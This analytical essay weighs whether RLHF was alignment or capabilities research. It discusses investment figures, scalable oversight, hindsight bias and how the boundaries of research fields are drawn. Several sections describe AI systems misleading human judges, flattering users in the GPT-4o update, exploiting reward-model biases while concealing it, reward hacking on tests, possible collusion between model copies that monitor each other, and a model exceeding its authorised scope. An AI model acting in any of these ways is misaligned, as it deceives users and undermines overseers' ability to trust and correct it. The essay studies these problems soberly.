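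### What the boom adds

In 2023, Christiano and Habryka had to guess how much money would follow, whereas Ngo could cite results. AI investment accounted for 39% of US real GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025. By August 2026, when *What just happened?* appeared, five technology companies were spending more on capital projects than the whole world was investing in oil and gas production.

The 39% figure compares the increase in AI investment with the increase in the whole economy, so it can be large when the rest of the economy grows slowly. It does not mean that AI makes up 39% of output. The figures are strong evidence against the view that money would move into AI slowly. They also weaken the overhang argument, whose defenders assumed that the hardware supply would be hard to expand. One commenter replied that chip manufacturing was already at capacity, so more investment could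 not produce many more chips in the short run.

It is much harder to tell from the figures what RLHF caused. They are consistent with ChatGPT creating a boom that would otherwise have taken years to start, but also with ChatGPT starting the same boom a few months before GPT-4 would have. The amount of spending doesn't settle which is right, because even a short delay postpones a lot of spending in a large industry. If companies are spending $400 billion a year on AI, for example, a three-month delay would postpone $100 billion, ten times Habryka's original estimate. Later products also attracted some of the money, and nobody knows how many of them would have existed without ChatGPT.

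Some people have still changed their minds about overhangs with hindsight. One reader of Ngo's history had once found the overhang argument extremely convincing, but now doubted that progress would have been much faster if enthusiasm for language models had begun four years later, with better chips. Another still thought that without ChatGPT, AGI might have come much later and then developed much faster. That reader was unsure whether the earlier start had been good or bad overall, and expected to stay unsure until some time between human-level AI and superintelligence.

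## What safety the work delivered

RLHF could have sped up AI progress a lot and still not been a mistake, if it also made AI much safer. Its developers expected it to make models behave better in ordinary use, teach researchers how training on feedback fails, and provide a first step toward scalable oversight. It could have done any one of these without the others, and customers mostly pay for better behavior.

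### Behaviour in ordinary use

InstructGPT answered more truthfully than GPT-3 and made fewer things up, although supervised fine-tuning accounted for some of the improvement. By 2023, according to Casper and colleagues, RLHF had become the main way companies prepared language models for release. They also reported that models trained with it still revealed private information, invented facts, flattered users and favoured particular political views, and that users could still bypass the models' restrictions with prompts.

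Marks, of Anthropic, takes a more favourable view of the record. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, he argued that current AI systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly hold back, and that outside safeguards also help. He did not credit RLHF alone, saying that many people think the main reason the systems hold back is "persona selection", the idea that a model learns many characters from human text and later training selects one. If they are right, other kinds of fine-tuning might also have selected a decent character.

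Christiano made a similar point about his own method in the footnote he added to his retrospective. He wrote that people overestimate how much RLHF changes a system's behaviour compared with the training developers would otherwise have used. If training on examples of good conversations would have produced nearly the same product, with nearly the same good behaviour, then RLHF deserves less credit for that behaviour as well as less blame for the AI boom.

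Ngo doubts that much of this behaviour should count as progress on alignment. He calls the field that grew out of it "product safety" or, less charitably, "brand safety". At OpenAI it began with attempts to stop early users of GPT-2 from generating pornography. Most of the company's alignment researchers saw the resulting filters and monitoring as a step towards guarding against catastrophic risks. Ngo also points out that OpenAI's later model GPT-4o expressed preferences that implied a Nigerian life was worth roughly 20 American ones. He doesn't know what caused this, so it isn't evidence against RLHF in particular, but it shows that a model can be polite in nearly every conversation and still have preferences its developers never chose.

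### Failures known by 2023

In their 2023 survey, Casper and colleagues divided the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which a better version of the method could address, and fundamental ones, which would need a different method or additional safeguards. They admitted that the boundary was not sharp. The tractable problems included careless labellers and the tendency of reinforcement learning to make a model's answers less varied. Two of the fundamental problems were that people cannot judge difficult work and that a model can easily mislead them. In one experiment they cited, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

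Comparisons also throw information away. Suppose labellers always give one kind of answer a value of 1. They give another kind a value of 10 when they notice its merits, which happens 40% of the time, and 0 otherwise. The second kind has the higher average value, 4 against 1, but labellers choose the first kind 60% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to those choices would score the first kind higher by

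$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

Reinforcement learning would then teach the language model to give the worse kind of answer.

Casper and colleagues also warned that a flaw in human judgement can spoil a model's training and its testing in the same way. Developers train the model to give answers that people approve of, and they usually judge the finished model by the same standard.

Researchers did not learn all of this by building RLHF. Christiano had expected trouble with judging consequences since 2015, and Casper and colleagues noted that many of the problems were old ones in machine learning. They also could not say how much RLHF caused some of the failures they listed. For example, models without RLHF also show sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, though RLHF makes it worse in some cases. Still, by 2023 researchers could examine working systems for failures they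 could previously only argue about.

### An experiment on misleading answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can learn to mislead people when nobody intends it to. The researchers started with two small models trained by imitation. One answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The researchers then trained both with reinforcement learning.

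For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' replies. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The programming result therefore comes from reinforcement learning against simulated human checking.

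People then judged answers to 250 questions from each task without knowing which version of the model had written each one. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per answer and could run their own tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
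|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after this training, but people approved of them more often. In the first setting, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that often passed every test the students thought of. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy improved and people were misled far less often.

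Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of this effect came from faults in the set-up. They accept the general danger, and Carroll had also worked on the 2023 survey with Casper. But they found that the code cut the passages to about 480 tokens before the model received them. By GPT-4o's assessment, the remaining text was not enough to settle the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward model received none of the passage. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models learned to choose a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

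In the general-preferences setting, one of the three, they then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. In the programming task, they found that the original experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged the dense, unreadable programs that misled the students.

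The original team replied that it had left the passage out deliberately, because a reward model without it is a reasonable stand-in for people who don't have time to check a long document. This is a fair defence of the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the language model should also lack most of the passage. The team said that many companies cut off long texts in the same way during training, but a model that lacks the information needed to answer a question still has no honest way to earn a better score.

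From their rerun, Chandna and colleagues conclude that the missing text entirely explains the original result. Yet when they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the choice of model or the instructions must also have mattered. Accuracy in that version also stayed close to chance. They say this shows no reward hacking, by which they mean a rising reward and falling accuracy. But Wen and colleagues were worried about approval rising without any improvement in accuracy, and flat accuracy doesn't rule that out.

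Neither team tested the case that matters most for scalable oversight, in which a very capable model knows the answer and its judge doesn't. In the original experiment, neither the language model nor the reward model had enough of the passage, and in the corrected one both had all of it. Researchers could test the dangerous case by giving the full passage only to the language model. The existing experiments provide weak evidence about ordinary RLHF and almost none about whether a well-informed model would exploit a poorly informed judge.

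### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

A commercial product provides clearer evidence that human approval can be a bad guide. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that the company finished releasing in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

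OpenAI first trains its chat models on ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

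Two changes that are harmless separately can together make training favour flattery, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.30 higher than a flattering one, and the users' signal scores the flattering answer 0.70 higher. If the users' signal has 20% of the weight, training still favours candour, because 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 is more than 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14. Now suppose another change halves the main signal's margin for candour to 0.15. Without the users' signal, training would still favour candour. With both changes, the main signal's weighted margin is only 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12, which is less than 0.14, so training favours flattery.

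OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The update did well on automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because users had liked it. OpenAI was using people's approval to check a model that it had trained partly on people's approval, which is the risk that Casper and colleagues had described.

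The episode concerns RLHF in a broad sense, because human ratings supplied part of the reward. But those ratings came from users pressing buttons, whereas the standard method uses comparisons by paid labellers following instructions. Chandna and colleagues consider this difference important, and accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in real products. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but outsiders have not tested it, because OpenAI did not publish a version of the update without the new signal.

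### Whether RLHF hides problems

Wentworth and later critics argued that RLHF removes the visible signs of misalignment but leaves the causes in place. Christiano agreed that RLHF would not remove bad behaviour that looks fine, but he did not think this would stop researchers from studying such behaviour. They can still train models without RLHF, or train a model with a weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. He thought RLHF would make realistic failures easier to produce, because it creates situations where a model can gain by misleading the person judging it.

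Researchers have since done what he described. Wen and colleagues used hurried evaluators as the weak overseers and known answers as the stronger check. Others have built models with known faults. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a model that they had trained to exploit the biases of RLHF reward models and to conceal that it was doing so (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). It reproduces a model that four teams had investigated earlier that year in an exercise to find hidden objectives. Researchers can use it to compare detection methods.

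However, a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. A detector that reads a model's internal activity had separated good programs from bad almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their own model, it did little better than guessing. The criticisms of their training set-up also apply here, but the result is a reason not to assume that success in a planned exercise will carry over to accidental faults.

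Critics also worry that RLHF gives developers a false sense of security and an excuse to avoid deeper fixes. Christiano saw little reason to expect that, without RLHF, superficial faults would force companies to look for deep solutions. He thought a company that ran into a problem RLHF could fix would adopt RLHF then, and that cruder methods could deal with most of the same problems anyway.

The evidence supports Christiano on whether researchers can still study the failures, but less so on false security. In April 2025, OpenAI already had people researching emotional reliance on its models, but that research was not part of the process for approving a release, and the company gave good ratings more weight than its expert testers' doubts. Users noticed the problem within days, but OpenAI would have had no such warning of a fault that users couldn't recognise. Still, this doesn't show that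 the company would have looked for deeper solutions if RLHF had never existed.

### Whether imitation is safer

Some safety researchers thought it would be safer to train models only to imitate people, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, including behaviour that nobody demonstrated. Christiano replied that the comparison should be between equally useful models, and that on this basis imitation was probably not safer, though he was uncertain. He suspected that the differences were small and that only experiments would settle the question. He also thought that if RLHF had risks of its own, people were much more likely to avoid them by understanding them than by hoping nobody would use the method.

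Wen and colleagues experimented on models that had learned by imitation before RLHF. RLHF left the models about as accurate as before but made them better at getting people to accept wrong answers, so by Christiano's own standard of comparison, it had made them less safe.

The corrected experiment changes the picture, because there the later version was also much more accurate. What matters to a user is how often a model is wrong and believed. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that people accept 46.7% of the imitating model's wrong answers and 70.2% of the RLHF model's, as Wen and colleagues found with general preferences. The share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted would be

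| Version of the experiment | Imitation only | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Original, accuracy 52% → 50% | 0.48 × 46.7% ≈ 22% | 0.50 × 70.2% ≈ 35% |
| Corrected, accuracy 49% → 72% | 0.51 × 46.7% ≈ 24% | 0.28 × 70.2% ≈ 20% |

In the second row, RLHF leaves users with fewer false beliefs, even though each remaining error is more persuasive. This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines figures from two experiments and its acceptance rates come only from questions that both original models got wrong. It also treats all errors as equal, so a lower total would offer little reassurance about an AI system that could cause a disaster with one persuasive error.

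InstructGPT doesn't settle the question either, because reinforcement learning made it more truthful than the supervised model on one test but more likely to invent information on another. The evidence therefore supports neither a general claim that imitation is safer nor Christiano's guess that the differences are small. Which method is safer seems to depend on whether the people or programs supplying the reward can tell a good answer from a bad one.

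### What became of scalable oversight

If that is right, the value of RLHF as a first step depends heavily on whether researchers have found ways to help people judge model outputs. Ngo claims that this next stage never came. If he means that nobody worked on it, his claim is too strong, because researchers have built and tested versions of most of the original proposals.

Recursive reward modelling led to experiments with AI-written criticism. Wen and colleagues' examples include a 2022 project in which models pointed out flaws in summaries and a 2024 project, to which Leike contributed, in which models helped people find bugs in code written by other models. Another group reported in 2024 that judges reached more truthful answers when the models debating were more persuasive. Researchers also had models break a task into parts or write test cases for a program. But Wen and colleagues add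 that most of this work, unlike the 2022 project, had not tested its methods on the subtle errors that mislead people, which are the ones scalable oversight most needs to catch.

Ngo has a higher standard. He wants a principled way for people to verify what an AI system has done, with some reason to expect it to work on much more capable systems. He considers debate the only proposal with substantial theoretical results, though he has not evaluated Irving's work on it in detail and nothing he has seen there strikes him as a major insight. Leike's case for recursive reward modelling relied on differences between a model's ability to produce an answer, recognise a bad one and explain what is wrong with it. Ngo finds the idea useful but can't see how to make it precise enough to predict anything about superintelligence.

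AI feedback is the part of the programme that companies have clearly adopted. Anthropic first used AI judgements in a method called Constitutional AI, then used models to write tests for other models, search for ways to provoke bad behaviour and help people answer questions. Ngo thinks the company now relies on such help too widely and haphazardly to know whether its current models are deceiving it. This was his impression from outside the company, and Marks's reply did not describe Anthropic's methods in detail.

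Marks thinks the work is worth doing because he hopes to develop each generation of AI safely with the help of the one before. For this to work, each generation must not seize power, and must be honest and capable enough to help make the next one safe. Much of that help involves tasks without a score, such as investigating an incident and reporting accurately what happened. Developers will need scalable oversight to train models for such tasks. Small improvements could therefore matter a great deal, for example by making the next model slightly less likely to sabotage safety research.

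Ngo replied that developers have no reliable sign of how close a system is to seizing power, so they could go on believing the plan was working until it failed. He also worried about using a model to supervise copies of itself. The copies might cooperate with each other more readily than unrelated models would, and if one failed, the others would probably fail in the same way.

Ngo also thinks scalable oversight may repeat the history of RLHF. Companies badly need a way to grade work that a program can't check, so that they can train models on it. He expects most research on the problem to produce methods that can improve current models but can't control much more capable ones. Marks concedes that some of his team's work already has commercial value, so scalable oversight raises the same question as RLHF about whether it is alignment or capabilities research.

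Judging by the record so far, Ngo is mostly right about the outcome but wrong to imply that little happened. Experiments with debate and AI-written criticism have been encouraging, and AI feedback is in regular use. But those experiments used the models of their time, so they can't show that people could verify the work of a system far more capable than themselves. Christiano promised that RLHF would make it easier to start on this problem, which it did, but he never promised that the next step would succeed.

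### The models of 2026

Current models provide a less direct test. In March 2026, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote on the blog Windows on Theory that more capable models are better aligned, but not by enough. His measures included how well models followed their developers' written specifications. He considered several problems unsolved, including dishonesty, reward hacking and models' vulnerability to people trying to make them misbehave. He presented all this as his intuition, illustrated with graphs he called fake, so it is an informed opinion without data behind it.

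Barak thought that models had arguably passed the level at which people could supervise them reliably, and that alignment had kept improving anyway. Many people had expected it to level off as RLHF "runs out of steam". Barak attributed the continued progress partly to the lack of serious scheming by models, which let developers use some models to monitor others. If he is right, critics were too pessimistic about this stage, although progress continued because developers found other methods, not because RLHF kept working by itself. He warned that if models did begin to scheme, developers would find it hard even to measure their alignment.

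A report later that year gave some reason to doubt the favourable half of his judgement. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. One model's results can't refute a trend, and a stricter standard for release could also have contributed to the decision. But the results support Barak's view that the improvement has not kept up with the stakes. The decision to shelve the model also compares well with OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o in 2025, when the company released a model despite its testers' doubts.

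It would be a mistake to credit RLHF with the general improvement or to blame it for GPT-6.1 Astra. Developers now combine human preferences with AI feedback and with rewards from programs that check answers. The models that cheated on programming tests in early 2025 came from a large expansion of reinforcement learning in general. Exceeding an authorised scope is a fault of systems that act on their own, which InstructGPT and the first ChatGPT hardly did. To find out how much human feedback contributes to a 2026 model's behaviour, a developer would have to train the same model without it and compare the two.

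## Which test decides whether research counts as safety work

Even if a developer trained the same model with and without RLHF and published every difference, people could still disagree about whether the method was safety research. Some would judge it by what its inventors were trying to do, and others by what happened to the AI industry afterwards. People in the dispute have used at least five tests and have rarely said which one they were using. The table applies each test to the project Christiano and colleagues published in 2017.

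| Test | Verdict from what people knew in 2017 | Verdict from what people know now |
|---|---|---|
| Aim: what the researchers were trying to do | Safety, according to the team's own documents | Safety for the 2017 project, less clear for the product work that followed |
| Problem: which difficulty the work addresses | Both, because goals that are hard to write down trouble safety researchers and ordinary engineers alike | Both, for the same reason |
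| Expected effect: what a reasonable person would have predicted at the time | Safety, as a sensible bet with some general benefit to machine learning | The same for the 2017 project, weaker for work after January 2022 |
| Differential progress: whether measurements show safety improving more than capability | No verdict, because the experiments measured only how well programs did their tasks | Unclear, because the answer depends on what counts as safety |
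| Outcome: what the work led to | No verdict | Both, with a clearer effect on products than on safety |

ChatGPT did not change the verdicts on the 2017 project's aim, problem or expected effect, and the outcome test can be applied only now. Much of the shift in opinion after ChatGPT therefore came from people adopting a different test, not from evidence that overturned an earlier verdict. Wentworth, who called RLHF capabilities work before ChatGPT, was arguing about expected effects and had no need to change his mind.

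The tests suit different purposes. Whether Christiano acted responsibly in 2017 depends on what he could reasonably have expected. A funder choosing between projects today should care more about what RLHF did. Researchers' aims are a poor guide for the funder, because sincere researchers can do harm and anyone can claim a good motive. Judging research by its expected effect is fairer to the researchers, but expectations are hard to reconstruct years later, so some researchers write theirs down when they publish.

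### A questionnaire on safety and capabilities

Some papers include a standard questionnaire about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. In one part, the researchers explain how their work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. They must then describe how the work could speed up capabilities or bring the danger closer. They also say whether it advances tasks that capabilities researchers already study, and whether it helps with any of a long list of general goals.

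That list includes "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness", the main things OpenAI trained InstructGPT for. Anyone who filled in the questionnaire for InstructGPT would have had to report a contribution to capabilities, however sincere the team was about alignment.

In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) completed the questionnaire in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. They studied what happens when people with different expertise give feedback but the training method treats all their judgements as equally reliable. In experiments with four simulated teachers, always consulting the most expert one raised a simulated walker's average reward from 259 to 890.

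Daniels-Koch and Freedman argued that better RLHF would help safety because alignment research is hard to specify as a task, whereas profits and clicks are easy to measure. Without good ways to train AI on hard-to-specify tasks, AI would improve faster at making money than at making itself safe. They also gave counterarguments, writing that reward models had already greatly improved language generation and that further progress could hasten existential risk. Further progress could also reduce the expertise needed to train a model, letting more people use advanced AI for antisocial purposes. They noted that researchers often describe such gains as reducing the alignment tax, though the gains plausibly bring dangerous AI closer. They expected the work to be good overall but were unsure.

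These answers are better evidence of what people could foresee than Habryka's memory of his conversations, because they have a date. Daniels-Koch and Freedman also cited a July 2022 paper by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika for the argument that methods like RLHF may advance capabilities. So a careful researcher could see the risk by late 2022, though that doesn't show that anyone could have seen it in 2017. The answers also don't mention investment and competition between companies, which became the critics' main complaint a few months later.

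Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, did list faster investment as a risk of their method. It keeps the reward model but replaces reinforcement learning with a simpler step. The language model writes 16 answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the developers fine-tune the language model on it, with a penalty for drift. In tests with many different settings, the reward rose in 85.4% of SuperHF's training runs, compared with 15.0% for RLHF. The team suggested that RLHF may have stayed inside large companies because it was so hard to get working, and that an easier method could make chatbots more usable, add to the "hype" about them and accelerate investment. ChatGPT had shown that this could happen by the time the paper appeared in October 2023, so it was sensible to include the risk.

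The main weakness of the questionnaire is that researchers grade themselves. Mukobi and colleagues answered that SuperHF produced no significant change in capabilities and a significant improvement on safety tests. But in their own tables, SuperHF did better than Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, on only five of eight measures of ethics and truthfulness. It did worse on the other three, and most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Their results for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, were better.

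Both papers also describe risks without giving probabilities or dates. A statement that a method "may" hasten dangerous AI can't turn out to be wrong, so nobody can use it later to judge how well the researchers understood their own work.

### Capability scores and rank correlation

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to replace such arguments with measurement. They checked whether the models that do best on safety tests are simply the most capable ones. If so, a company could train a larger model, get a better safety score and advertise general progress as progress on safety.

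They began with the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They rescaled each test to have the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighting of the tests that separated the models most. If $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled result on test $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that test, the model's capability score is

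$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j\, z_{ij}$$

Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. The score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the models' results.

Ren and colleagues then compared the capability scores with results on each safety test, using Spearman's rank correlation. This measure ignores the size of the scores and considers only the order of the models. If there are $n$ models and no ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is

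$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on safety. Four of them differ by one place between the two rankings, so the squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. The two alignment tests they examined had much higher correlations with capability, at 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, which relies on visitors' votes. For comparison, they cited a correlation of 81.5% between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, and found an average of 67.5% between pairs of capability tests. They concluded that alignment tests like these largely measure capability and leave plenty of room for safetywashing.

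That conclusion is stronger for MT-Bench than for Chatbot Arena. The 67.5% measures how closely capability tests correlate with one another, while the alignment figures measure how closely a test correlates with the combined score. Since the combined score captures 70.8% of the variation, a typical capability test should have a correlation with it of roughly √0.708, or 84%. Some of that correlation is automatic because the tests make up the score, but Chatbot Arena's 62.1% is still a good deal lower. Whatever else Chatbot Arena measures need not be safety, since visitors may just like longer or friendlier answers.

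A correlation across models also can't show what a training method caused. If three base models of increasing capability scored 10, 20 and 30 on a safety test, and RLHF raised their scores to 60, 70 and 80, the correlation with capability would be 100% both before and after. Yet RLHF would have added 50 points to every score, more than the 20-point gap between the weakest and strongest models. When all the models in a comparison have had similar training, their ranking doesn't show how much that training helped.

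When Ren and colleagues analysed base models separately, they found a lower correlation between MT-Bench and capability, at 64.2%, and some of the best base models did better than many chat models. On this test, capability can therefore make up for a lack of fine-tuning. But this compares different models, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning improved any one of them.

InstructGPT comes closer to the necessary experiment, since OpenAI compared it with GPT-3 models of the same size. InstructGPT was more truthful and did worse on several standard language tests. Someone who counts truthfulness as safety and those tests as capability would conclude that the training favoured safety. But OpenAI trained InstructGPT above all to be helpful. If helpfulness counts as a capability, as in the questionnaire, the same experiment can make the training look like capabilities research. Better measurements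 would not resolve this disagreement about which qualities count as safety and which as capability.

### What people could have known

Anyone who judges RLHF by its outcome also has to avoid exaggerating how predictable that outcome was. The classic evidence on this comes from *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 paper. Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each event had four possible outcomes. One group did not learn the outcome. The other four groups each read that a different outcome had occurred, so three of them had false information. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome from the facts in the account.

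Students who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 such comparisons, the average probability was higher among students who believed the outcome had happened, by a mean of 10.8 percentage points. Believing an outcome also affected which facts students considered relevant. On a seven-point scale, students who did not know the result gave a relevance rating of 4.28 to the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats, while those who thought the British had won rated it 5.78.

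In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have without knowing the result. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely. In a third, students estimated the answers of other students who did not know the result, and their estimates for the reported outcome were 8.7 points higher. Someone in 2026 deciding what Christiano should have foreseen in 2017 is in a similar position to the students in the third experiment.

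FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these experiments and two failures. Chen and colleagues successfully repeated the second experiment with 890 people in 2021. A 2025 study by Seda and colleagues was one of the failures. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings, so the general effect is better supported than the exact figures from 1975.

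People should still learn from outcomes. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen the Gurkas win two of four wars just like this one, and so gives them a 50% chance in the next. If the Gurkas win again, the judge has seen them win three of five and can reasonably raise the estimate to 60%. The mistake would be to believe that 60% had been the right estimate before the fifth war. In *Hindsight bias*, he later described his contribution as devising tasks that separated this error from genuine learning.

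ChatGPT is a good reason to expect that the next alignment method that makes models easier to use will also attract investment, but it doesn't show that this was obvious in 2017, when RLHF had barely been tried on language. By January 2022, however, OpenAI had reported that its labellers preferred a small InstructGPT model to a far larger GPT-3. Criticising the decision to build products with RLHF therefore requires much less hindsight than criticising the original research.

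Fischhoff's figures also suggest how much to allow for hindsight. Telling students that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it, and at most multiplied them by 3.5. Suppose a fair estimate in 2017 would have given RLHF a 10% chance of helping to start a commercial boom, or odds of 1 to 9. Doubling those odds raises the chance to 18%, and multiplying them by 3.5 raises it to 28%. An error of this size could make a reasonable gamble look careless, but it isn't large enough to make a remote possibility look certain. However, years of living with chatbots may affect people's judgement more than one sentence in a student exercise.

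Hindsight can lead critics to blame the inventors of RLHF too much for failing to foresee the chatbot boom. It can also lead defenders to underestimate the inventors' part in it, because if the success of chatbots now seems inevitable, it is easy to believe that somebody else would have produced one at about the same time.

### Moving the boundary afterwards

People can also respond to an outcome by changing what they count as part of the field. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, examined how scientists describe their work to the public. He called it "boundary-work" when they emphasised selected characteristics of science to separate it from some other activity. Scientists have done this to gain authority and money, exclude rivals and protect their independence from politicians.

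One of Gieryn's examples is John Tyndall, a prominent public advocate of science in Victorian Britain. Tyndall wanted public support for science, but the Church had authority over education, and many people credited practical engineers, not scientists, with the steam engine and the telegraph. He described science as useful and based on observation when he contrasted it with religion, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he contrasted it with engineering. Tyndall emphasised whichever side helped his case, but Gieryn did not consider this dishonest, because science really has both sides.

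RLHF can also be described in two ways. OpenAI presented InstructGPT to the public as more aligned and to customers as more useful. At Anthropic, Askell and colleagues contrasted their practical assistant with alignment research that was mostly theoretical. They could equally have contrasted their focus on honesty and harmlessness with ordinary product development. All these descriptions can be true, so an accurate description of RLHF doesn't by itself show which field the work belongs to.

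The choice of test greatly affects how much safety research AI companies appear to do. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put 31 of these, or 39%, in a category called "enhancing human feedback", which includes debate and AI feedback as well as RLHF. They noted that no clear boundary separates safety research from capabilities research. If a critic rejected the whole category, the total would fall to 49 papers, and the share devoted to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would rise from 24% to 39%.

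Gieryn's account of phrenology shows how drawing a boundary around science can affect a field's record. Phrenologists claimed to judge a person's character from the shape of the skull. Anatomists in early 19th-century Edinburgh argued that the theory was too vague to test and that its supporters relied on popular opinion, and they succeeded in excluding it from science. Edinburgh University refused phrenology's leading local advocate, George Combe, a professorship of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Scientists later adopted some ideas from Franz Joseph Gall, phrenology's founder. The boundary therefore allowed people to credit science with the useful ideas and attribute only the failures to phrenology.

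Alignment researchers could do the same. Suppose their field completes ten projects, of which two make AI safer, three mainly speed it up and five have no effect. If they reclassify the three harmful projects as capabilities research, the field has two successes in seven projects and has done no harm. Hostile critics could reclassify the two successes as ordinary engineering that companies would have wanted anyway, leaving eight projects with no successes and three that did harm. Either way, the record no longer shows what happens when people set out to do alignment research, which is what a funder or a young researcher needs to know.

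Ngo calls much of the work on models' everyday behaviour "product safety", which denies alignment research credit for some of the most visible benefits. Defenders of RLHF can credit it with that behaviour and attribute the commercial boom to the chat interface. Either claim might be right, but people should require the same standard of evidence for the good effects as for the bad ones. It would also help to keep the label a project's developers gave it at the start. By that rule, RLHF counts as alignment research, and everything it caused counts as a result of alignment research, including any part of the boom.

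### Commitments made in advance

In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that such records would be more reliable if people who make complicated decisions publicly stated the beliefs those decisions depend on, which he calls "cruxes". He says they should also admit when one of these beliefs turns out to be false and announce when they start relying on different ones. He wants individuals to do this in their own names, because nobody in particular has to answer for a group's statement. He thinks that if Amodei had publicly discussed his intention for Anthropic not to advance capabilities, employees and alignment researchers could have responded better when the company began to advance them.

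Christiano's original estimate of the size of model that debate would need was off by a factor of a hundred. If he had published that estimate with a date, people might have seen that it was wrong before OpenAI made InstructGPT its default model. They could then have asked whether the original reasons for the work still applied.

Written estimates also guard against faulty memory. In a study Fischhoff describes, people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When they tried to recall their predictions two weeks to six months after the trips, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The researchers could detect this only because they had kept the original numbers. The questionnaire on safety and capabilities would be more useful if it also required numbers and dates.

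However, some important beliefs can't fail in this way. Christiano's defence depends partly on the belief that somebody else would have developed RLHF, which no event after 2017 could have tested directly. Researchers could also commit only to predictions that are easy to fulfil. Or they might have to keep a belief private, because explaining why an idea is dangerous can require describing it.

In the comments, Jan Kulveit said he thinks money and status change what people believe, so that they sincerely come to see work that brings them either as harmless or even helpful. Intelligent people, in his view, only find better justifications. If he is right, even an honest statement of someone's reasons might be a rationalisation. Kulveit guessed that changing the incentives would be better than relying on people to sacrifice their own interests.

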